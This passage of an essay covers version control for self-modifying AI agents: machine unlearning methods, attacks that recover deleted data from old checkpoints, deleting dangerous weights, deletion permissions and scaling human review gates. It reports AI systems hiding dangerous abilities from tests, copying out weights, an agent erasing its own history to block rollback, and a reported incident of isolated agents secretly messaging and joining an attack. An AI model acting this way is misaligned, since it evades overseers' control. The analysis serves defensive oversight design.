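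### Removing data from a trained model

Weights are harder to deal with, because no key unlocks only Alice's share of them. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
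2. Train a separate model on each shard, without sharing anything between the models.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save a checkpoint, then add the second slice, continue training and save again, until the model has seen every slice.
4. Answer each question by a vote among the models.
5. To remove a record, go back to the last checkpoint from before its slice and retrain from there without it.

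Suppose there are 20 shards of 50 slices each, and Alice's record is in slice 31 of shard 7. The operator loads the checkpoint saved after slice 30 and repeats the last 20 stages for that shard. The other 19 models stay as they are. The operator also has to delete the old checkpoints for slices 31 to 50 of shard 7, since they were all trained on Alice's record.

Using 20 shards reduces the work of one removal to a twentieth. With R slices per shard, the operator repeats on average (2R + 1)/(3R) of the shard's training, or about two thirds for R = 50, so one removal takes about a thirtieth of the computing needed to retrain everything. The reduction is smaller when several requests arrive together, because eight random requests would affect about seven of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on shopping data and 2.45 times for 18 requests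 on pictures of house numbers, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model saw too little data. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

The saved checkpoints make SISA practical. Without them, the operator would have to start training again, because nobody can work backwards from a trained model to its state before it learned from a particular record. According to *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025), every known method of exact unlearning for neural networks requires some retraining.

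SISA is a poor fit for large language models. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the operator would have to store 1,000 checkpoints and run 20 models for every answer. For an agent, it may be simpler to train a separate adapter for each customer and delete Alice's when she asks. But lessons from one customer's sessions then wouldn't help the others.

An operator can also go back to a clean checkpoint of a single model. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the order of training examples, random seeds and learning rates, then replayed training with blanks in place of the deleted examples. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run in which those examples had no effect.

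This saves little computing when many deleted examples are scattered through training. To delete m random examples, starting from a checkpoint just before the first of them, the operator must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, which is half for one example and 95 percent for 20. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5 percent of examples from the largest model's training, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. The method works best for recent data. If Alice joined last week, the operator has to repeat only a week of training. The log can be a privacy problem if its labels for the deleted examples identify her, so Abdullah X suggests replacing those labels with protected codes.

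For models trained without such a log, *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes an approximate method that uses ordinary checkpoints, even ones saved billions of tokens before the unwanted data appeared.

### Why the old checkpoints have to go

After retraining without Alice's data, an operator might want to keep the old model in case the new one performs badly. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with both models can recover more of the deleted data than someone with only the old one.

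Their attack favours words that became less likely after the deletion. If p is a word's probability under the old model and p′ its probability under the new one, the attack scores the word as

p′ × (p/p′)^w,

with w greater than 1. Suppose the old model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.4 and "York" 0.5, while the new model gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The old model alone would choose York. With w = 2, Leeds scores 1.6 and York 0.5, so the attack picks out the word that the deleted record had made more likely.

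The researchers gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Model and data | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news and books | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama2-7B, news and books | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, invented authors | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama2-7B, invented authors | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

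The new model alone revealed very little about the deleted data, so the retraining had worked. The danger came from keeping the old model, or from an attacker who had saved its word probabilities before the deletion. A stored delta between the two versions is just as dangerous if someone can combine it with one model to rebuild the other.

Deleting these versions also removes places to roll back to. If Alice's record entered the training at version 40 and the agent is now on version 100, only versions 1 to 39 are clean. But the operator has to repeat the later stages when retraining, and can save clean replacements along the way. These replacements are new candidates and need testing.

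### Unlearning without retraining

Because retraining takes so much computing, most research on deleting data from language models looks for ways to adjust the finished model instead. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven such methods. It checked whether each model forgot the chosen data, kept its other abilities, avoided revealing what it had forgotten, and gave its provider evidence of the deletion. None of the methods passed all four tests. Ten failed to preserve the model's other abilities well enough, and the eleventh produced a model that revealed which data it had forgotten.

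The evidence of deletion comes from comparing the new model with the original, so the provider has to keep the original at least until the check is finished. Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps using the original after that, to draft every answer, and rejects drafts that seem to contain the deleted data. This improved the scores, but it keeps the data in use behind a filter, which defeats the purpose if someone has asked for erasure.

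Knowledge that seems to have been deleted can also come back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites experiments in which further training recovered more than 88 percent of such knowledge, and notes that even training on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats it as an open question whether current methods remove knowledge or only suppress it. This is a serious problem for an agent that keeps training, because it could pass a deletion test today and fail the same test next month. The operator can't keep Alice's data to repeat the test, but could plant invented records, delete them in the same way, and check periodically whether they return.

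Testing the model also isn't enough to show that the whole agent has forgotten something. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries, caches and any snapshot that could restore the data among the things an operator has to deal with. It describes an experiment that removed medical information from both a model and its memory. Searches no longer found any of the deleted memories, but the model still answered 73 percent of the related questions correctly, perhaps partly from knowledge gained elsewhere.

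### Destroying a dangerous version

A version can also be too dangerous to keep, even if it contains no personal data. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström uses this to argue against Anthropic's promise to preserve its models. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model may hide them, and people often discover new abilities months after release. A company might find out only then that its model can help build biological weapons. If it shut the model down but kept the weights, an outsider could still steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and shouldn't have made it if such a case is plausible.

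A reader's comment below the essay suggests moving the weights to a high-security site with no network connection. Researchers could study how the dangerous behaviour arose, and the company could delete the weights on a fixed date. This addresses the risk of escape well but the risk of theft only partly, since someone with access to the site could still steal the weights.

The fixed date matters because small risks add up. If the chance of theft is 1 percent a year, the total chance is about 10 percent over ten years and 39 percent over fifty. Researchers would probably learn most of what they could in the first year or two. The danger might fade as defences improve or other models gain the same ability, so the company could review the date. But it should have to justify any extension.

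*Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". It considers the reply that an unconditional promise could help people make deals with misaligned AI agents, but doubts that such a promise would be credible. A promise with stated safety exceptions would be easier to believe. I think that is right, but the exceptions need definite triggers, such as an outside reviewer's finding that the model poses a specific danger. Otherwise, a company could use them to justify deleting any model it no longer wanted to store.

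Deleting one file may not be enough. If version 8 is dangerous, version 7 may have almost the same abilities, and someone could rebuild version 8 from version 7 and a stored delta, or from a saved training state. Unlearning the dangerous knowledge isn't a safe substitute for deletion, since further training might bring it back. The company can still keep version 8's test results, along with a hash of its weights so that investigators could recognise an exact stolen copy.

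### Who may delete

The file-handling agent shouldn't have permission to delete its own history, since it could remove version 7 to free disk space or to prevent a rollback. But if nobody has that permission, Alice's address and the dangerous weights will remain stored.

People can misuse deletion too. Xu and colleagues cite attacks in which specially prepared requests to forget data removed a model's refusal behaviour. Deletion requests can also expose the data of people who didn't make them. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that for some tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by asking for those records to be deleted.

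Deletions can reveal other people's data. Suppose a service publishes the median salary of five people, who earn 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 thousand. An attacker adds four false salaries of a million each, which raises the median from 40 to 60. Deleting two of them lowers it to 50, and deleting the other two returns it to 40. The attacker has now seen three real salaries instead of one. Handling deletions in batches would reveal fewer of these intermediate medians.

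Customers will often tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested how well memory systems follow such requests. One system, A-MEM, could overwrite notes but not delete them, so it handled nearly all requests to replace information but failed most requests to delete it. An agent should therefore pass deletion requests to a separate process and tell the customer the information is deleted only after that process confirms it.

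Xu and colleagues distinguish the party that requests a removal from the one that authorises it and the one that carries it out. In a version store, the agent should only ever be able to make the request. A workable rule would have six steps:

1. Anyone affected, or the agent, asks for a deletion and gives a reason.
2. Software takes the material out of use, which someone can still reverse.
3. An authorised person checks who is asking, whether the law requires the operator to keep the material, and whether an investigation needs it.
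4. A process outside the agent's control finds everything that could restore the material, including backups, summaries and deltas, and deletes it along with any keys.
5. The same process tries to recover the material, to check that the deletion worked.
6. A log records who approved the deletion, when and why, and which versions it affected, without recording what they contained.

The authorised person shouldn't be able to refuse Alice's request to delete her data just because keeping it would make a rollback easier. Deleting a dangerous version needs a different safeguard, because it could destroy evidence of the company's mistakes. Two people from separate teams should have to approve the deletion, and the weights can stay offline while they decide.

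A rollback must not undo a deletion. The operator should store the deletion log where a rollback can't change it, and repeat the logged deletions whenever someone restores an old backup. The log should identify requests by random numbers rather than by name or content, because even an entry saying that Alice asked the operator to erase a medical record would reveal something about her.

Nobody has to approve each routine deletion. When an operator sets a 30-day limit on old memory versions, that decision authorises the deletions that follow, and the software can record each one. Investigators need a way to suspend the limit if they discover a fault on day 29. The agent must not be able to change the limit, because it could erase its whole history by setting the limit to zero days.

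## What it costs to keep every change undoable as autonomy grows

An operator with one file-handling agent can read every change it proposes. But if a company runs 2,000 of these agents and each proposes five changes a day, it has 10,000 changes to review daily. If each review takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 208 full-time reviewers.

Storage is a small problem by comparison. If each change to the agents' notes and instructions takes 1 KB, the whole company adds 10 MB a day. Versions of weights need far more space, but the total still grows only in proportion to the number of versions.

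Testing takes more computing. The gate that Tayebati and colleagues built replays up to five sessions for each candidate, which would be up to 50,000 replays a day here, and reliably testing a small effect takes many more. Their software also retests the accepted rules together. If an operator did this after every adoption, and each adopted rule added one saved case, the first 200 rules would take about 20,000 replays in total and the first 2,000 about 2 million.

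The table shows what happens to each cost if the agents propose and adopt twice as many changes.

| Cost | Effect of twice as many changes |
|---|---|
| Storing the changes | Doubles |
| Testing each candidate | Slightly more than doubles, because later candidates face stricter tests |
| Rerunning every saved case after each adoption | Roughly quadruples |
| Having a person review every change | Doubles |
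| Waiting for a review | Stays short until the reviewers are fully occupied, then keeps growing |
| Pairs of changes that might affect each other | Roughly quadruples |

The amount of human review only doubles, but an operator will usually run out of reviewers before computers. The operator can rent more computers within minutes, while finding and training another 208 people who understand the agents could take months.

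### When the reviewers can't keep up

Even a small shortage of reviewers causes long delays. With 200 reviewers, the company falls behind by 400 changes every working day. After 250 working days the backlog is 100,000 changes, and a new change waits more than ten days for review. Reviewers under that pressure may also start approving changes they have barely read.

A gate that only filters out bad changes doesn't reduce the review load enough. The Self-Healing Harness kept 54 percent of the rules its agents proposed. At that rate, the company would still need about 112 reviewers to check every change that passed. To manage with about four, it needs a gate that accepts or rejects 98 percent of changes without human review and sends the other 2 percent, or 200 a day, to people.

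The reviewers then set the rules of the gate instead of deciding whether most changes take effect. These rules include how much damage to a protected case is acceptable and which changes go to a person. One mistake in them can affect 9,800 changes a day. A change to the gate therefore deserves far more than ten minutes of attention, and the operator should keep the gate's earlier versions too.

The company could hire one more person to check a random sample of the changes that the gate adopts without referring them to a reviewer. This would work well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the gate adopts all 9,800 daily changes, and one in 1,000 is seriously harmful. A reviewer who checks 48 a day will find a harmful one about every 21 working days, and by then the gate will have adopted about 200 harmful changes.

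The share of changes that people see also shrinks as the agents learn faster. If each agent proposed 50 changes a day instead of five, the same four reviewers could look at only one change in 500.

### What later changes depend on

Suppose an agent has made 200 changes, and the 50th added a rule that files nobody has opened for a year are unimportant. Change 120 added a clean-up procedure that uses this rule, and change 160 set a schedule based on how long the procedure takes. The operator then discovers that the rule is wrong, because the customer keeps tax records that nobody opens for years. Removing the rule puts the next 150 changes in doubt.

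The operator could go back to version 49. That is quick, and version 49 is a combination of changes that has already run, but the agent loses the 150 changes made since, most of them probably good. Some may have been safety fixes. If change 130 stopped the agent from deleting files in use, going back restores that fault.

The other choice is to remove only change 50 and retest the rest. This keeps most of what the agent learned, but nobody has run changes 1 to 49 together with 51 to 200, so the result is a new candidate, version 201, that has to pass the gate like any other. Even if each later change has only a 2 percent chance of depending on change 50, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 150 does.

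The work this creates depends on how the changes build on each other. If each change builds on one earlier change, picked at random, then on average only three of the 150 later changes depend on change 50, directly or indirectly. If each builds on two earlier changes, about 13 do. If each builds on the one just before it, all 150 do. Losing an early change is much worse because more changes depend on it. When each change builds on one random earlier change, an average of about 39 later changes depend on the fifth.

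A record of what each change relied on would show the operator which changes to retest first, though it would miss any dependence that nobody recorded. If version 201 fails its tests and a single later change is responsible, the halving search described earlier will find that change in at most eight more rounds.

In an emergency, an operator can use both methods. Once someone has checked the later changes for safety fixes, the operator can make version 49 active to stop the damage at once, then prepare version 201 without rushing.

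### The return of GPT-4o

Users build on a version too, and the operator usually has no record of what they built. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested within hours. By the following Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman had announced that GPT-4o was back (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025).

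Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Standard ability tests don't measure the time a user has spent learning to get good results from a particular model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the change. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical uses, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Many users objected most to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they show why some people objected but not how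 many ChatGPT users felt that way.

OpenAI could reverse the change within days because it still had the old model. This is a good argument for keeping versions, but keeping a version in use is a bigger commitment than storing it. OpenAI ran GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. When it announced the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to switch models for uses such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had improvements based on that feedback, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

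The name "GPT-4o" also covered several versions. Developers could once use OpenAI's API to reach the version that ChatGPT was using, but Wu notes that the company removed it in February 2026. The newest fixed version still available there dates from November 2024. OpenAI may well have stored the later weights, but that doesn't help a developer whose product was built around them.

An operator can make a version change less disruptive by moving users at different times, but this requires software that can tell them apart. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

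### Finding a fault before it spreads

A rollback helps less with every action the faulty version takes before anyone notices. Suppose all 2,000 agents adopt a bad rule at once. Each agent does 20 jobs an hour, and the rule causes damage in one job in a hundred, or 400 times an hour in total. The operator becomes suspicious after ten cases, which takes 90 seconds, and then needs an hour to find the cause and roll back. Another 400 cases occur during that hour.

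If only 20 agents had adopted the rule, the first ten cases would have taken two and a half hours to appear, and the hour of investigation would have added four more. Releasing the change to a few agents first means the fault is found later, but it cuts the total from 410 cases to 14. The other 1,980 agents also have to wait for the change, which is a loss if the change is good.

A small trial is also poor at finding rare faults. Twenty agents working around the clock do 9,600 jobs a day. A fault that affects one job in 100,000 has about a 9 percent chance of appearing on the first day. After a full release, it would occur about ten times a day.

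Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agent but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means. For economic and informational harms, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. These figures probably overstate the problem, because incidents that someone stops early are less likely to be recorded.

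Detection is more urgent when agents share what they learn. Suppose one agent learns the bad rule, and every agent that has it passes it to one more agent each hour. Then 16 agents have it after four hours, 256 after eight, and all 2,000 after eleven. Rolling back the first agent at that point achieves little, because the others still have the rule and may teach it to that agent again. Agents should only be able to share a lesson by submitting it to a common gate. Each copy should carry the number of the change it came from, so that the operator can withdraw every copy together.

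Keeping agents apart can be difficult, as OpenAI found in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate. According to an investigation that Perez cites, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A learned change didn't cause the incident, but agents that can pass messages without anyone knowing can also pass on lessons that never went through a gate, and a group that large can do a lot in four days.

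### Reviewing less, and keeping less

The operator can sort changes by risk and have people review the dangerous ones. If the riskiest 2 percent get 20 minutes of review each, the next 8 percent get two minutes each, and the rest go straight to the gate, the company needs about 12 reviewers.

This gives up protection against changes that look safer than they are. The note that the Drafts folder contains nothing important would probably have counted as low-risk because it concerned only one folder, but it led the agent to delete contracts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends human review for changes whose consequences are serious or unclear. It allows a trained classifier to help sort changes, but not to be the only thing enforcing a rule the agent must never break. Fixed limits on permissions are better for that. Sorting changes by what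 an agent could do with them is also safer than sorting by how they read. A note that the agent consults before deleting files belongs in a higher tier than a note about a customer's preferred report layout.

Testing changes in batches saves computing. The gate tests several changes together, accepts them all if they pass, and tests each one separately if they don't. If a fraction q of changes is harmful and a batch contains b of them, the average number of tests per change is

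1/b + 1 − (1 − q)^b.

If 1 percent of changes are harmful, testing 10,000 of them in batches of ten takes about 2,000 tests. But at least 9 percent of the rules that agents proposed to the Self-Healing Harness fixed one thing and damaged another. At that rate, the best batch size is four, and the company needs about 5,600 tests. The formula also assumes that a harmful change always makes its batch fail, but the benefits of three good changes can hide the damage from a fourth. Changes that are harmless alone can also do damage together, as OpenAI suspected of its flattering GPT-4o update.

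Batches are also harder to undo, as that update showed. Storing each change separately avoids the problem and takes little extra space for text.

Letting old versions expire saves storage and leaves fewer versions to keep compatible with current tools. The operator could keep hourly versions for a day, daily versions for 30 days and monthly versions for a year, which leaves 66 versions instead of 8,760 hourly ones. But an operator who discovers a fault from eight months ago may have to go back almost a month further than necessary, and can't identify the exact change that caused it.

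Expiry affects users more when it ends access to a version they are using. OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept them available to developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and education customers can turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This gives users time to discover what they depended on, which the operator may not have known either.

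### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have a similar shortage of reviewers. In the US, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves through retraining could therefore require repeated applications. To avoid this, the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application.

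The agency's advice is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It isn't binding, and the FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, including how often they will happen and whether software will make them automatically.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
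3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For automatic updates, it suggests limiting what the software may change. Tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against the slow drift described earlier. Manufacturers also have to keep the test data away from the people developing the software. The FDA asks whether they have a plan for rolling back an update.

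One of the FDA's invented examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software's detection of real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original's. A retrained model that meets these conditions can go into use. The manufacturer then finds that another retrained model can predict emergencies before they start, and wants to advertise this. Although the new ability looks like an improvement, that requires a new application because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

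A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application too. Selling a device that departs from the plan can be illegal, and the FDA can seize it.

One example is Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. Its developers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

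Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, though, according to research reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. One reason may be that a plan covers only what the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal for similar plans, notes that makers of innovative systems often can't anticipate their changes when they apply.

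The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems in general. Under Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes or if a change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance. The exception in Article 43(4), described earlier, covers changes to a learning system that the provider specified and documented in advance.

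*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be. That question is especially difficult for agents. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank on European regulation, warns that the intended purpose of an agentic system can be hard to determine. Such a system can also move into a higher risk category when someone, possibly a customer rather than the provider, puts it to a new use. A file-handling agent that learns to sort job applications into folders could become a tool for ranking applicants without anyone planning it.

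An operator can use advance approval without any regulator. For example, the operator might allow the file-handling agent to set its time limit anywhere between 10 and 60 seconds and to save notes about how customers name their folders, but not to change its own permissions. The gate then accepts any change within that range that passes the tests. The drawback is that if the agent has 20 settings with two permitted values each, approving the values one by one approves about a million combinations that nobody has looked at. The operator should test the extremes of the range together before approving it, and set a date for reviewing it.

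### Whether a system that must ask falls behind

One argument against this approach is that a company whose agents need permission to change will lose to a competitor whose agents don't. The delay in getting approval may matter more than the reviewers' wages. Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle allows 144 versions in a 30-day month. If every version had to wait two days for a person's approval before work on the next could begin, Cursor would produce only about 14.

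The company could keep training while it waits. It would still produce 144 versions and stay about two days behind its competitor. But each rejection would cast doubt on the nine or ten versions built on the rejected one, so this works well only if rejections are rare.

Medical devices provide some evidence for the argument. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell AI devices that don't change after release. A fixed model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change, so a rule meant to keep devices safe can make them worse.

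The opposing argument is that unreviewed changes do more harm through failures than good through speed. Tayebati and colleagues' finding that at least 9 percent of proposed rules were harmful gives this some support. Suppose review loses 0.1 units per proposed change through wages and delay, where one unit is the benefit of a typical good change. If review catches all of these harmful changes, it is worthwhile once their average damage exceeds about 1.1 units. If it catches half, the threshold is about 2.2. A bad rule about report layout might do less damage than that, but one about deleting files could easily do a hundred times more.

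Ma and Wu's result suggests the opposite, since their robot did best without a gate when it had a good training method. Neither experiment had a reviewed system compete with an unreviewed one over months of real work, counting the losses from failures. That comparison would be worth making, because the answer probably depends on the kind of work. For changes that are easy to undo and do little damage, I think the company that asks for approval less often will usually win. For changes that affect payments, deletions or private data, one failure could lose that company more than it gained from months of being slightly faster.

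A competitor may still skip the reviews if other people bear the losses from its failures. When an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a contract, the customer bears most of the loss unless the company has to pay for it. Liability would make the careless company's prices reflect the damage. Common rules would also help, because a company loses much less by waiting for reviews if its competitors have to wait too. Perez reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. But that proposal concerns how fast companies develop new models, and it wouldn't stop a company from letting the agents it has already released change themselves without review.
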